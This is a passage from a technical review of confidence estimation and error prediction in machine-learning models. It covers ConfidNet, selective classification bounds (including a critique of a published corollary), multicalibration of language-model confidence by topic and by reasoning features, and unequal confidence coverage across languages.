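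Training the module to minimise squared error failed because the network's loss falls as the network learns, and the module mostly tracked that overall fall instead of the differences between pictures. Yoo and Kweon therefore trained it on pairs of pictures to predict only which had the higher loss. The resulting scores rank pictures but do not estimate the size of the loss.

On the CIFAR-10 pictures, choosing by the module's predictions gave an accuracy of 91.0% in the last round, compared with 90.6% for choosing by the entropy of the network's own probabilities and 87.6% for choosing at random. The entropy is the self-estimate for log loss, so the module added little to what the network's output already provided. The module helped more in locating the joints of human bodies, where the network produces maps of likely positions instead of class probabilities. Its predictions correlated at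 0.68 with the actual loss, compared with 0.45 for an entropy computed from the maps.

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduces ConfidNet, a second output for classifiers. The method trains a classifier, freezes it, and then trains a small network on the classifier's last internal layer to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. This probability differs from the chance that the answer is right. If a calibrated model with two labels has confidence 0.8, the probability it gives to the true label averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Reading 0.68 as a 32% chance of error would give an advantage of −0.0144, although the order of the cases would be unchanged.

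Corbière and colleagues found that ConfidNet ranked errors better than the classifier's confidence did in all six of their tests. The gains in area under the precision-recall curve for errors were largest for small models. This area rose from 37.7% to 57.4% for a small network that reads handwritten digits, compared with 72.0% to 73.7% for a larger network on CIFAR-100. The gains in AUROC were between 0.2 and 0.7 points and showed no such pattern. If these gains aren't due to chance, some combination of ConfidNet's score and the confidence has an advantage over the confidence alone, so the classifiers' confidence could have been better.

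ConfidNet mostly did worse when trained on held-out pictures than on the classifier's own training data. For the digits, the precision-recall figure fell to 33.4%, because an accurate classifier makes few errors on a small held-out set. But training data can understate how often the classifier errs on new pictures. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training pictures but only 66.0% of held-out ones. An error predictor that assumed the training data's 4% average error rate for new pictures would be 30 points too low on average, which alone adds about 0.09 to its squared error.

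Gollakota and colleagues use their theorem to pose a dilemma for classifiers with a second output. When training ends, one of two things must be true:

- The second output hardly improves on the self-estimate, which anyone can compute from the first output alone.
- The second output improves on it clearly, so the first output is not optimal, and the difference between the two estimates shows where it fails.

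They consider it ideal for a well-trained model if the error predictor cannot win. If it does win, the model has a real fault, because the error prediction and the model's probabilities come from the same internal layers, so the network already computes what it needs to correct those probabilities.

They offer one reply themselves, that a second output may help during training by revealing regions where multicalibration fails. They compare it to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The second network should fail by the end, but only because it has helped to improve the first. Yoo and Kweon's design makes such an effect possible, since their module influences the main network for the first 120 of 200 passes through the data. But that influence can also do harm. According to *The frame-level leakage trap*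 (2026), a network that also predicts its own uncertainty may lower its training loss by predicting high uncertainty everywhere instead of improving its other predictions. Its designers therefore train the main outputs alone for 55 passes before they train the uncertainty output.

The other reply is that some tasks have no self-estimate to beat. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that outlines an object in a picture after a user clicks on it. The usual score is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. A second output of the model predicts this score.

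The probability that each pixel belongs to the object doesn't determine the expected overlap. Suppose a user clicks on a shirt, and the model outlines the shirt, which covers 100 pixels. The rest of the person covers another 100, each with a 40% chance of belonging to the intended object. If the user means the whole person 40% of the time and the shirt otherwise, the overlap is either 0.5 or 1 and averages 0.8. If the 100 pixels outside the shirt belonged to the object independently of each other, about 40 would, and the overlap would be close to 100/140, or 0.71.

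*Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) points out that earlier systems scored outlines by their confidence in the object's name, which doesn't measure how good the outline is. For tasks like this, the second output provides an estimate that the first does not, so the dilemma doesn't apply. Kirillov and colleagues used the predicted overlap to help select the 1.1 billion outlines in a dataset. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) lists these scores among the settings one can vary to produce a set of candidate outlines, at least one of which is good enough with a chosen probability.

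Second outputs are still used in 2026, often for such tasks. *Robust LEO Attitude Determination via Sun-Horizon Fusion Using Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) describes a system that works out a satellite's orientation partly from the Earth's horizon. One network finds the horizon in a picture, and a small added part estimates how many pixels off that horizon may be. The designers freeze the first network while they train the added part, so the training can't make the first network less accurate.

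*Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026) describes a program that outlines organs for radiotherapy and flags pixels for manual review if their confidence is below 0.7. Confidence here means 1/(1 + σ²), where σ² is a predicted variance, so 0.7 isn't a 70% chance of being right. Users would have to check separately how often pixels with that confidence are wrong.

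### What to do after a win

The most direct response is to replace the confidence s with 1 − g, where g is the error predictor's estimate. This works whatever caused the failure, as long as the features that g uses are available whenever the model is used. One can then train a new error predictor on new data to see whether it can still beat the corrected confidence.

Collecting more data makes sense if the model is undertrained on some kinds of input. The best inputs to collect are those where g is well above the self-estimate. A high g alone is not enough, because coin flips also have a high error rate, and labelling more of them doesn't improve a model whose confidence is already 0.5. If the error predictor's advantage comes from outside information, such as the patient's history, the developers would have to add that information as an input.

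Deferring to a person helps only if that person does better on those cases. In the emergency-room study, Alur and colleagues considered policies that, for each of the seven groups, admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. One policy admits all patients in the highest-risk group and leaves the rest to physicians. It automates 7.6% of decisions and has the same error rates as the physicians alone, because they also admitted everyone in that group.

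Another policy automates 86% of decisions and leaves physicians only the group where their judgement adds most. It reduces unnecessary admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of patients with no bad outcome. But it admits only 97.4% of patients who do have a bad outcome, whereas physicians admit 99.7% and clinical guidelines require at least 99%.

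## Does confidence that cannot be beaten also rank errors well?

Suppose a hospital's doctors have time to read only 40% of its X-rays, so a model must read the other 60%. The hospital wants the model to read the ones it is most likely to get right. The model's confidence only has to rank the X-rays correctly for this, and a confidence of 0.8 needn't mean that 80% of the readings with that confidence are right.

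Researchers call this selective classification. The definition in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) combines a predictor with a gate that returns or withholds each answer, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and the selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. The 1,000 patients from the earlier threshold example give these figures:

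| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Perfect ordering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 85.8% | 100% | 14.2 points |
| 0.90 | 30% | 91.7% | 100% | 8.3 points |
| 0.95 | 10% | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0 points |

A perfect ordering puts every case the model gets right before every case it gets wrong. If the model is right on a share a of all inputs, the selective accuracy of a perfect ordering is 1 at any coverage c up to a, and a/c at higher coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this standard the selective classification gap.

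### Noise and ranking error

Only someone who already knew the outcomes could produce a perfect ordering. If all patients with confidence 0.8 have the same 20% chance of an error, and nothing in their X-rays tells them apart, no method can pick out the wrong answers among them. Let acc(x) be the model's true accuracy on input x. The best ordering that the inputs allow starts with the cases where acc(x) is highest. A step in Rabanser and Papernot's proof splits the gap exactly, with each term standing for selective accuracy at the same coverage:

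gap = (perfect ordering − best ordering the inputs allow) + (best ordering the inputs allow − ordering by confidence).

The part in the first bracket comes from noise. The part in the second is the ranking error, which a better confidence could remove.

The two-group model has confidence 0.8 everywhere, so its confidence can't rank the cases. If it answers a random half of the inputs, 80% of its answers are right. Answering only group A would raise that to 90%, and a perfect ranking would raise it to 100%. Half of the 20-point gap between random and perfect selection is ranking error, and the other half is noise. But removing the ranking error would also make the hospital refer every case in group B to a doctor. Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may abstain more often on some groups than on others.

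Their main theorem divides the gap differently. The gap is at most the sum of label noise, approximation error and ranking error, plus allowances for small samples, imperfect training and changed inputs. They define approximation error as the average of |acc(x) − p∗(x)| over accepted cases, where p∗(x) is the true probability of label 1. But acc(x) equals p∗(x) wherever the model predicts label 1, however bad that prediction is.

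This makes the theorem false as printed. Suppose a model always predicts label 1, and label 1 occurs 30% of the time on every kind of input. At any coverage up to 30%, the gap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, but the label noise is 0.3 and the approximation error and ranking error are both zero. Measuring the accuracy lost by not predicting the likelier label repairs the theorem. That loss is 0.4 here. The ranking error is then unnecessary in the bound, because noise and lost accuracy already add up to the model's error rate. The exact split into noise and ranking error is therefore more useful for judging a confidence.

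Noise can make up much of the gap in practice. Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap for the small language model Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Averaged over all coverages, the gap was 0.107 on the full test, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may also include questions that are clear but hard.

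### Rescaling without reordering

Many recalibration methods replace each confidence with a new value that depends only on the old one. If higher confidences always get higher new values, the order of the cases stays the same. At any coverage, the model then answers the same cases with the same accuracy, so neither the gap nor the ranking error changes. Rabanser and Papernot make this point, but they also say that such rescaling reduces their approximation error. That error depends on the confidence only through the choice of cases to answer, so it doesn't change either.

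Recalibration can make the ranking worse if it gives different confidences the same new value. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 in half of its answers and 0.7 in the other half, and these values match its accuracy on each half. Replacing both with 0.8 leaves the model calibrated, but its selective accuracy at 50% coverage falls from 90% to 80%, because all the answers are now tied and the half to keep is picked at random. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, scores tied cases by their expected error rate under a random order, so the result doesn't depend on how the data are sorted. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, a recalibration method that creates many ties.

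The most common method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores for all labels by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two labels this never changes the order of the confidences, but with three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two inputs with three labels each:

| Raw scores | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 3 |
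|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

They argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But the order stays reversed beyond such a temperature, and in this example the second input comes first at every temperature above about 1.7. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. In Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same work, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a small image classifier from 0.142 to 0.008 but its average gap only from 0.086 to 0.085.

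A model can also rank errors badly even if its curve of accuracy against coverage looks sensible. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines rank-calibration, a condition weaker than calibration, under which answers with lower confidence are wrong at least as often, on average, as those with higher confidence. Rank-calibration guarantees that raising the confidence threshold never increases the error rate among the accepted answers. But the two-group model meets this condition trivially, because all its confidences are equal, and it still has a ranking error of 0.1 at 50% coverage.

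### Does a small advantage guarantee a good ranking?

If no function of the input can beat a model's confidence, the confidence equals acc(x) on essentially every input. Ordering by confidence is then the best ordering the inputs allow, and the ranking error is zero at every coverage. Rabanser and Papernot's Corollary 1 extends this to confidences that can be beaten slightly. It states that at every coverage

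ranking error ≤ √(2 × best advantage),

where the best advantage is the largest that any error predictor in a class can achieve. They conclude that a model with a small best advantage comes close to a perfect ordering at every coverage. That conclusion fails for coin flips. A confidence of 0.5 on every flip can't be beaten, but half of the accepted answers are wrong at any coverage, so the gap at 50% coverage is 0.5. All of it is noise.

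The corollary is also false. Suppose a model predicts label 1 for every input. On 99% of inputs, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.80. On the other 1%, its confidence is 0.81 and it is always wrong. The best advantage over all functions of the input is 0.01 × 0.81² ≈ 0.0066, so the corollary implies that the ranking error is at most about 0.11. But a hospital that accepts only the most confident 1% of answers gets only wrong answers, when it could have had 80% right by choosing from the rest.

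| Coverage | Accuracy, ordered by confidence | Accuracy, best ordering | Ranking error | Limit in Corollary 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.784 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.11 |

The corollary fails at every coverage below about 7%. These are the coverages that matter to someone who wants only the safest answers.

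The proof begins correctly. Let d(x) be 1 if only the best ordering accepts x, −1 if only the ordering by confidence accepts it, and 0 otherwise. The ranking error is then E[a · d] / c, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four later steps fail:

- **The sign.** The proof replaces the error e with the label minus the predicted label. The two are equal where the predicted label is 0 but have opposite signs where it is 1, so mistakes of the two kinds can cancel. In the earlier example of a predictor that is calibrated and multiaccurate but overconfident in group B, the ranking error at 50% coverage is 0.1, but the proof's expression for it is zero. Reversing the sign of d wherever the predicted label is 1 fixes this.
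- **The weight function.** The proof treats d as a member of the weight class in the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues because its values lie between −1 and 1. But that class contains only differences between an error predictor and the self-estimate. Where d is 1 and the confidence is 0.8, the error predictor would have to give a chance of error of 1.2.
- **The coverage.** The proof drops the division by c on the grounds that c is at most 1. Dividing by a number below 1 makes the result larger, and at 1% coverage it makes it a hundred times as large.
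- **The mixtures.** The theorem needs the best advantage among mixtures of the error predictors with the self-estimate. The proof uses the best advantage of the unmixed predictors and adds a factor of 2 to compensate, but no fixed factor is enough. In the two-group model, the error predictor that gives 0 in A and 0.4 in B has no advantage, although the ranking error is 0.1.

The same corollary and proof appear in Rabanser's August 2025 thesis and in the October 2025 revision of the paper. The revision changes other parts of the argument. For example, the thesis recommends binning to improve the ranking, but the revision advises against it.

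### A bound that does hold

A correct bound follows from the exact formula for the best advantage over all functions of the input, E[(s − acc(x))²]. The argument has three steps:

1. Ordering by confidence accepts the inputs with the highest s, so E[s · d] can't be positive. Therefore E[acc · d] ≤ E[(acc − s) · d].
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. So E[(acc − s) · d] ≤ √E[(acc − s)²] · √E[d²].
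3. The average of (acc − s)² is the best advantage. The average of d² is the share of inputs that one ordering accepts and the other doesn't, which is at most 2c.

Dividing by c gives

ranking error ≤ √(2 × best advantage ÷ c).

For the counterexample, this gives a limit of 0.51 at 5% coverage, where the ranking error is 0.16. At 1% coverage the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

A small change to the two-group model shows that the bound can't be made tighter at 50% coverage. Suppose confidence is negligibly higher in group B than in group A. At 50% coverage, the model then answers only group B and is right 70% of the time instead of 90%. The ranking error is 0.2, which equals the bound, √(2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 0.2. At any coverage c above one half, a tighter bound holds because the orderings can disagree on at most a fraction 2(1 − c) of the inputs. With a best advantage of 0.01 and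 90% coverage, it limits the ranking error to 0.05 instead of 0.15.

For the bound to guarantee a ranking error of at most 0.05, the best advantage must be at most 0.000625 at 50% coverage and only 0.0000125 at 1% coverage. Training error predictors cannot confirm that the best advantage is this small, because each predictor's advantage is only a lower bound on it.

The bound also fails if the best advantage is taken over a restricted class of error predictors. In the four-cell example, error predictors that only add up separate effects of the two attributes have no advantage. The confidence is 0.5 on every input, so it cannot rank them, and a model that answers half of the inputs has to choose that half at random. It is then right on 50% of them. It would be right on 80% if it answered only the two cells where its predicted label is usually correct. The ranking error is therefore 0.3, although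 the best advantage in the restricted class is zero.

Corollary 1's limit of √(2 × best advantage) is correct for a different quantity, the ranking error multiplied by the coverage, which is the number of avoidable wrong answers as a share of all inputs. In the counterexample, this product is 0.008 at 1% coverage, or eight avoidable errors per 1,000 inputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes a measure of selective classification that uses this weighting, interpreted as the average risk of undetected failures. The weighting suits a hospital that wants to limit its total number of errors. It is less useful to a patient whose X-ray is among those accepted, since the model is wrong on all of them in this example.

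### A large advantage with a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot also claim the converse, that a large advantage is "a certificate of poor ranking". A model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere is a counterexample. Suppose four equally common kinds of X-ray have accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the model's confidence is 0.2 too high on each. An error predictor that uses the true error rates has an advantage of 0.2² = 0.04, four times the advantage in the two-group model. But the model's confidence puts the four kinds in the right order, so its ranking error is zero at every coverage.

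Replacing this confidence can make it worse for selecting cases. An error predictor that always gives the average error rate, 0.35, has an advantage of 0.0275 over the self-estimate. If the hospital used it to correct the confidence, every case would get a confidence of 0.65. The Brier score would improve, but the hospital could no longer use the confidence to tell easy X-rays from hard ones, and selective accuracy at 50% coverage would fall from 75% to 65%. A hospital that uses confidence to select cases should therefore also compare selective accuracy at the coverage it needs before replacing that confidence.

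Recalibrating first can prevent this kind of advantage from being misleading. A strictly increasing rescaling doesn't change the ranking error, so the corrected bound also holds with the best advantage that remains after such a rescaling. In this example, subtracting 0.2 from every confidence leaves an advantage of zero, and the bound correctly gives a ranking error of zero.

### The image experiments

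Rabanser and Papernot tested the link between advantage and ranking on three sets of pictures: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, which has 196 models of car. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and trained an error predictor on its internal features after each pass through the training data. They compared four sources of confidence:

- the network's highest probability;
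- the same probability after temperature scaling;
- self-adaptive training, which changes the labels of uncertain pictures during training and adds an extra class for abstaining;
- an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks.

An ensemble can reorder pictures because its confidence is lower where the five networks disagree. Rabanser's thesis shows the effect with a larger network on CIFAR-100. A single network and an ensemble were both right on 77.0% of all pictures, but when they answered only half of the pictures, the single network was right on 93.4% and the ensemble on 95.3%. Rabanser also tested a score that takes less compute, based on how much a network's answers change during a single training run, and it reached 95.1%.

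On CIFAR-10, the error predictor's advantage hardly changed during training for any of the four methods. For the other two datasets, the table sets the change in advantage beside the average gaps and calibration errors in the thesis:

| Method | CIFAR-100: gap | ECE | Growth in advantage | Cars: gap | ECE | Growth in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.033 | 0.052 | large | 0.030 | 0.040 | large |
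| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 | large | 0.029 | 0.027 | large |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.034 | near zero | 0.026 | 0.037 | some |
| Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.026 | near zero | 0.022 | 0.025 | near zero |

(The thesis prints the gap for self-adaptive training on the cars as 0.26, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.026.)

As Rabanser and Papernot expected, the methods that left more room for the error predictor also had larger gaps. On CIFAR-100, however, they had larger calibration errors too, and an ECE of 0.045 alone lets an error predictor gain an advantage of at least 0.045² ≈ 0.002 without reordering any pictures. The car pictures give better evidence that ranking matters, because temperature scaling had a lower ECE on them than self-adaptive training but left more room for the error predictor. Overall miscalibration is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.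 The comparison is rough, because the networks in the error-predictor experiment were trained on only 80% of the training pictures, while the gaps and ECEs may come from networks trained on all of them.

The plots show only how much an error predictor's advantage over each method's confidence has changed since the first pass through the data, so they can't establish that any method's confidence was unbeatable, not even the ensemble's. The advantage may already be clear after one pass, when a network is still poorly trained.

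Rabanser and Papernot nevertheless conclude that the size of the advantage "precisely quantifies the remaining ranking error". Their own results don't fit this well. They say there is more room for improvement on the cars than on CIFAR-100, but with the network's highest probability as the confidence, the average gap was slightly smaller on the cars (0.030) than on CIFAR-100 (0.033). The gap also includes noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the ranking error. A more direct test would order the same test pictures once by confidence and once by the error predictor, then compare selective accuracy at each coverage. Any improvement from the error predictor's order, beyond what chance would explain, is a lower bound on the ranking error of the confidence.

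## Do language models' confidences hold up across subgroups?

A language model has no single confidence. People obtain one in several ways, and each gives a different self-estimate of the error. Here is an invented example for one answer to a multiple-choice question:

| Source of the confidence | Calculation | Confidence | Self-estimate of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Probability of the chosen letter as the model's next output, divided by the total for A, B, C and D | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 | 0.10 |
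| Agreement among samples | Share of ten repeated answers that match the commonest one | 7 / 10 = 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | The percentage the model writes when asked | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| True/False score | Probability of "True", divided by the total for "True" and "False", when a new prompt asks whether the answer is correct | 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Separate judge | Another model's estimate that the answer is right | 0.60 | 0.40 |

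Suppose answers like this one are wrong 30% of the time. An error predictor that gives them a 0.3 chance of being wrong then has an advantage of 0.0625 over the stated confidence, 0.04 over the answer probabilities, and none over the agreement among samples. A report that a second model "beats the model's confidence" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which confidence was used.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several of these sources on 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, answer probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, hedging phrases such as "probably", and stated percentages. The researchers used human ratings to convert the hedging phrases into probabilities. The order can change when the model writes a free answer, because there are no answer letters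 to compare. For free answers, the average probability of the words in the answer had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for hedging phrases.

### Groups of prompts

A confidence score can be too high for questions about academic citations and too low for questions about state capitals, yet still be calibrated over both together. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, where they apply multicalibration to the problem. Tabular data has columns that can define groups, such as age or occupation, but a prompt has none. The researchers therefore built groups by clustering prompts with similar meanings and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics.

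They started from the True/False score, which goes back to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, and corrected it group by group with the iterative algorithm. The plain algorithm overfitted. On all six question sets, its squared error was higher than that of a single curve fitted to all the scores. A revised version corrects all predictions above or below a threshold at once, so each correction draws on more cases, and it stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls. These are the squared errors on three of the sets, averaged over four language models:

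| | MMLU | TriviaQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/False score | 0.3045 | 0.2802 | 0.3767 |
| One curve for all prompts | 0.2281 | 0.2008 | 0.1727 |
| Plain algorithm with groups | 0.2517 | 0.2078 | 0.1898 |
| Revised algorithm with groups | 0.2254 | 0.1974 | 0.1727 |

The revised algorithm did much better than the original score, but nearly all of the improvement came from rescaling. On MMLU, the single curve accounts for 0.0764 of the 0.0791 improvement. The groups add only 0.0027 there and nothing on MathQA. The MathQA score of 0.1727 is what a constant forecast would get if the models answered about 22% of the questions correctly, so the True/False score seems to have contained almost no information about which answers were right.

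### Groups from the written reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues kept the groups of prompts and added groups based on how the model had reasoned. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answer questions from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two sets that require short written answers, TriviaQA and PopQA. The starting confidence was again the True/False score.

A larger model, Gemma4-31B, then read each chain of thought, without the original question or the correct answer, and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty about a fact it needed, whether it treated at least two answers as plausible, whether it revised an earlier claim, and whether it checked a step by a second method. Each question defines a group, and the groups overlap.

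The table gives squared errors on held-out questions. The second row is for a constant forecast equal to the share of right answers.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 83.3% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 21.1% |
| Constant forecast | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| True/False score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Rescaled without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
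| Corrected on topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected on reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected on both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning groups to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

By the equivalence, the confidence corrected on both topic and reasoning groups supplies an error predictor. Its advantage over the topic-corrected confidence is about 0.014 on MMLU, 0.025 on MMLU-Pro, 0.023 on TriviaQA and 0.005 on PopQA. The MMLU advantage implies a witness of size at least 0.007, so the topic-corrected confidence was not multicalibrated for weight functions that can use the reasoning. A check by topic would not have found this, since the average calibration error within topics on MMLU was, if anything, slightly lower before the researchers added the reasoning groups (0.008, against 0.010 after). The PopQA result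 is the least certain, because its gain is close to the standard error of each score (0.004).

The computer-security answers described at the start, which came from MMLU, show one difference that the topic groups missed. Among those given with about 76% confidence, 50.0% were right when the reasoning had compared several plausible answers, and 90.6% were right when it had not. These percentages imply 17 right answers out of 34 and 48 out of 53. In a single comparison, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers chose this case as an illustration from many topics and confidence levels, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

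Fedorova and colleagues show results for six MMLU topics, including nutrition and applied ethics, among answers with an original confidence above 90%. In all six, the rescaled confidence was too high where the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low where it didn't. This explains why correcting for reasoning groups alone also reduced the calibration error within topics, although the algorithm wasn't given the topics. On PopQA, this correction reduced the worst topic's error from 0.436 to 0.192, while correcting for the topics themselves reduced it to 0.090.

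Simple features of the text provided much of the benefit of Gemma's answers to the ten questions. The researchers replaced those answers with the length of the reasoning and the frequency of expressions such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Adding these features to the topic groups lowered the squared error on MMLU from 0.127 to 0.118, compared with 0.112 for Gemma's answers.

The confidence score in this study was a weak baseline, however. Even after rescaling, the True/False score did hardly better than a constant forecast on MMLU (0.137 against 0.139). Its prompt contained the question and the final answer but not the reasoning. A score computed with the reasoning included might already reflect uncertainty expressed there. Fedorova and colleagues considered including it but preferred to use groups, because the correction then works with any starting score and keeps confidence calibrated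 within each topic.

### When extra groups help

Fedorova and colleagues also ask when extra groups can lower the final squared error. They assume an algorithm that always makes the correction with the highest value, which in the basic version is the share of inputs it affects times the squared gap. Extra groups can help only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- At some step, a correction on an extra group is worth more than the best correction on the original groups.
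- When the algorithm has finished with the original groups, the predictor still fails on an extra group by more than the tolerance.

If neither condition holds, the algorithm makes the same corrections with or without the extra groups. The reasoning groups met the first condition on all four question sets.

Meeting a condition doesn't guarantee an improvement. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common inputs. The original collection has one group, containing inputs 1 and 2, and the extra group contains all three inputs.

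| Input | True rate | Start | Original group only | With everyone added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared distance from true rate | | 0.48 | 0.053 | 0.24 |

When the group "everyone" is added, the most valuable correction raises the predictions for inputs 1 and 3 together from 0.2 to 0.8, their average rate. Input 1 then has the same prediction as input 2, and no group contains only one of them, so later corrections can't separate them. The algorithm stops because the remaining gaps are within the example's tolerance. Each correction lowers the squared error, but the best first correction leads to a worse result. An error predictor that still had the starting predictions could tell inputs 1 and 2 apart.

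The choice of questions also matters. Fedorova and colleagues applied the method to BeaverTails, a dataset of requests and responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Adding the ten original reasoning groups to the topics only lowered the squared error from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five further questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way to cause harm, lowered it to 0.102, but the highest calibration error for any topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

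### One threshold for many languages

Systems often apply one confidence threshold to speakers of different languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this on services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They gave the services 1,000 requests addressed to a digital assistant, each in 51 languages, and asked which of 59 tasks the user wanted. A request counted as handled automatically if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise went to a person.

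For a question about the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right task with a confidence of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Only the English request would clear the threshold for an automatic answer. Over all requests, 59% cleared it in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains part of this gap, but among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, the English version still cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the service.

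A model's confidence can be calibrated in both English and Swahili and still be high less often in Swahili. For gpt-6-luna, the expected calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure, and the researchers detected no difference. Multicalibration across languages would make the stated error rates correct for each language, but it wouldn't make the model serve their speakers equally well.

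Separate thresholds don't remove the gap either. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors among the handled requests, English coverage was still 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. Translating the requests into English first reduced this gap to between 6.7 and 13.7 points. At the shared threshold of 0.9, translation reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points on requests that a service got right in both languages.

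The problem is worse for harder questions in African languages. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested models on school and university questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of the answer probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. It could have answered 50.8% if the same answers had been ranked perfectly.

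Rescaling the confidence separately for each language cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. An ECE of 0.43 means that an error predictor given only the language and the confidence could have had a large advantage, at least 0.43² ≈ 0.18. But the rescaling didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, and the share of questions a model could safely answer stayed at 7.5%.

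The low AUROC may reflect questions that are harder for the models in the African languages, rather than confidence that ignores available information. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the African level, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level. Training an error predictor on the African-language answers would be a more direct test, since it could do better than rescaled confidence only if the confidence had left out information.

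The source of the confidence can matter more in one language than in another. In Grimbly's tests, stated confidence and answer probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for answer probabilities. The prompts used to get the two kinds of confidence also led to different answers on 27% of the African-language questions, so an auditor has to score each confidence against the answer that came with it. Terranova and colleagues studied seven languages with far more speakers online, including French, Hindi and Japanese, and also found the best calibration in English. Calibration still varied with language after they accounted for accuracy.

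A shared confidence ranking can also distribute computing power unevenly across languages. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that sends the lowest-confidence questions from a small model to a larger one. With a single ranking for English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, the share of questions sent on differed by up to 30.33 percentage points between languages. Giving every language the same quota removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy.

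Their results also show that finding likely errors is not enough for such a system, because the larger model may make the same errors. Low confidence predicted where the larger model would correct the smaller one with an average AUROC of 0.705 on sorting texts by topic, but only 0.510, close to chance, on questions of knowledge and reasoning.

### Probes and separate judges

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Kadavath and colleagues trained one in 2022 to estimate whether a model would know an answer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes their probe as a single linear layer. A probe trained on right and wrong answers is an error predictor that uses these activations. To show that the activations add something beyond rescaling the model's confidence, the probe must have lower squared error than the model's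 recalibrated confidence.

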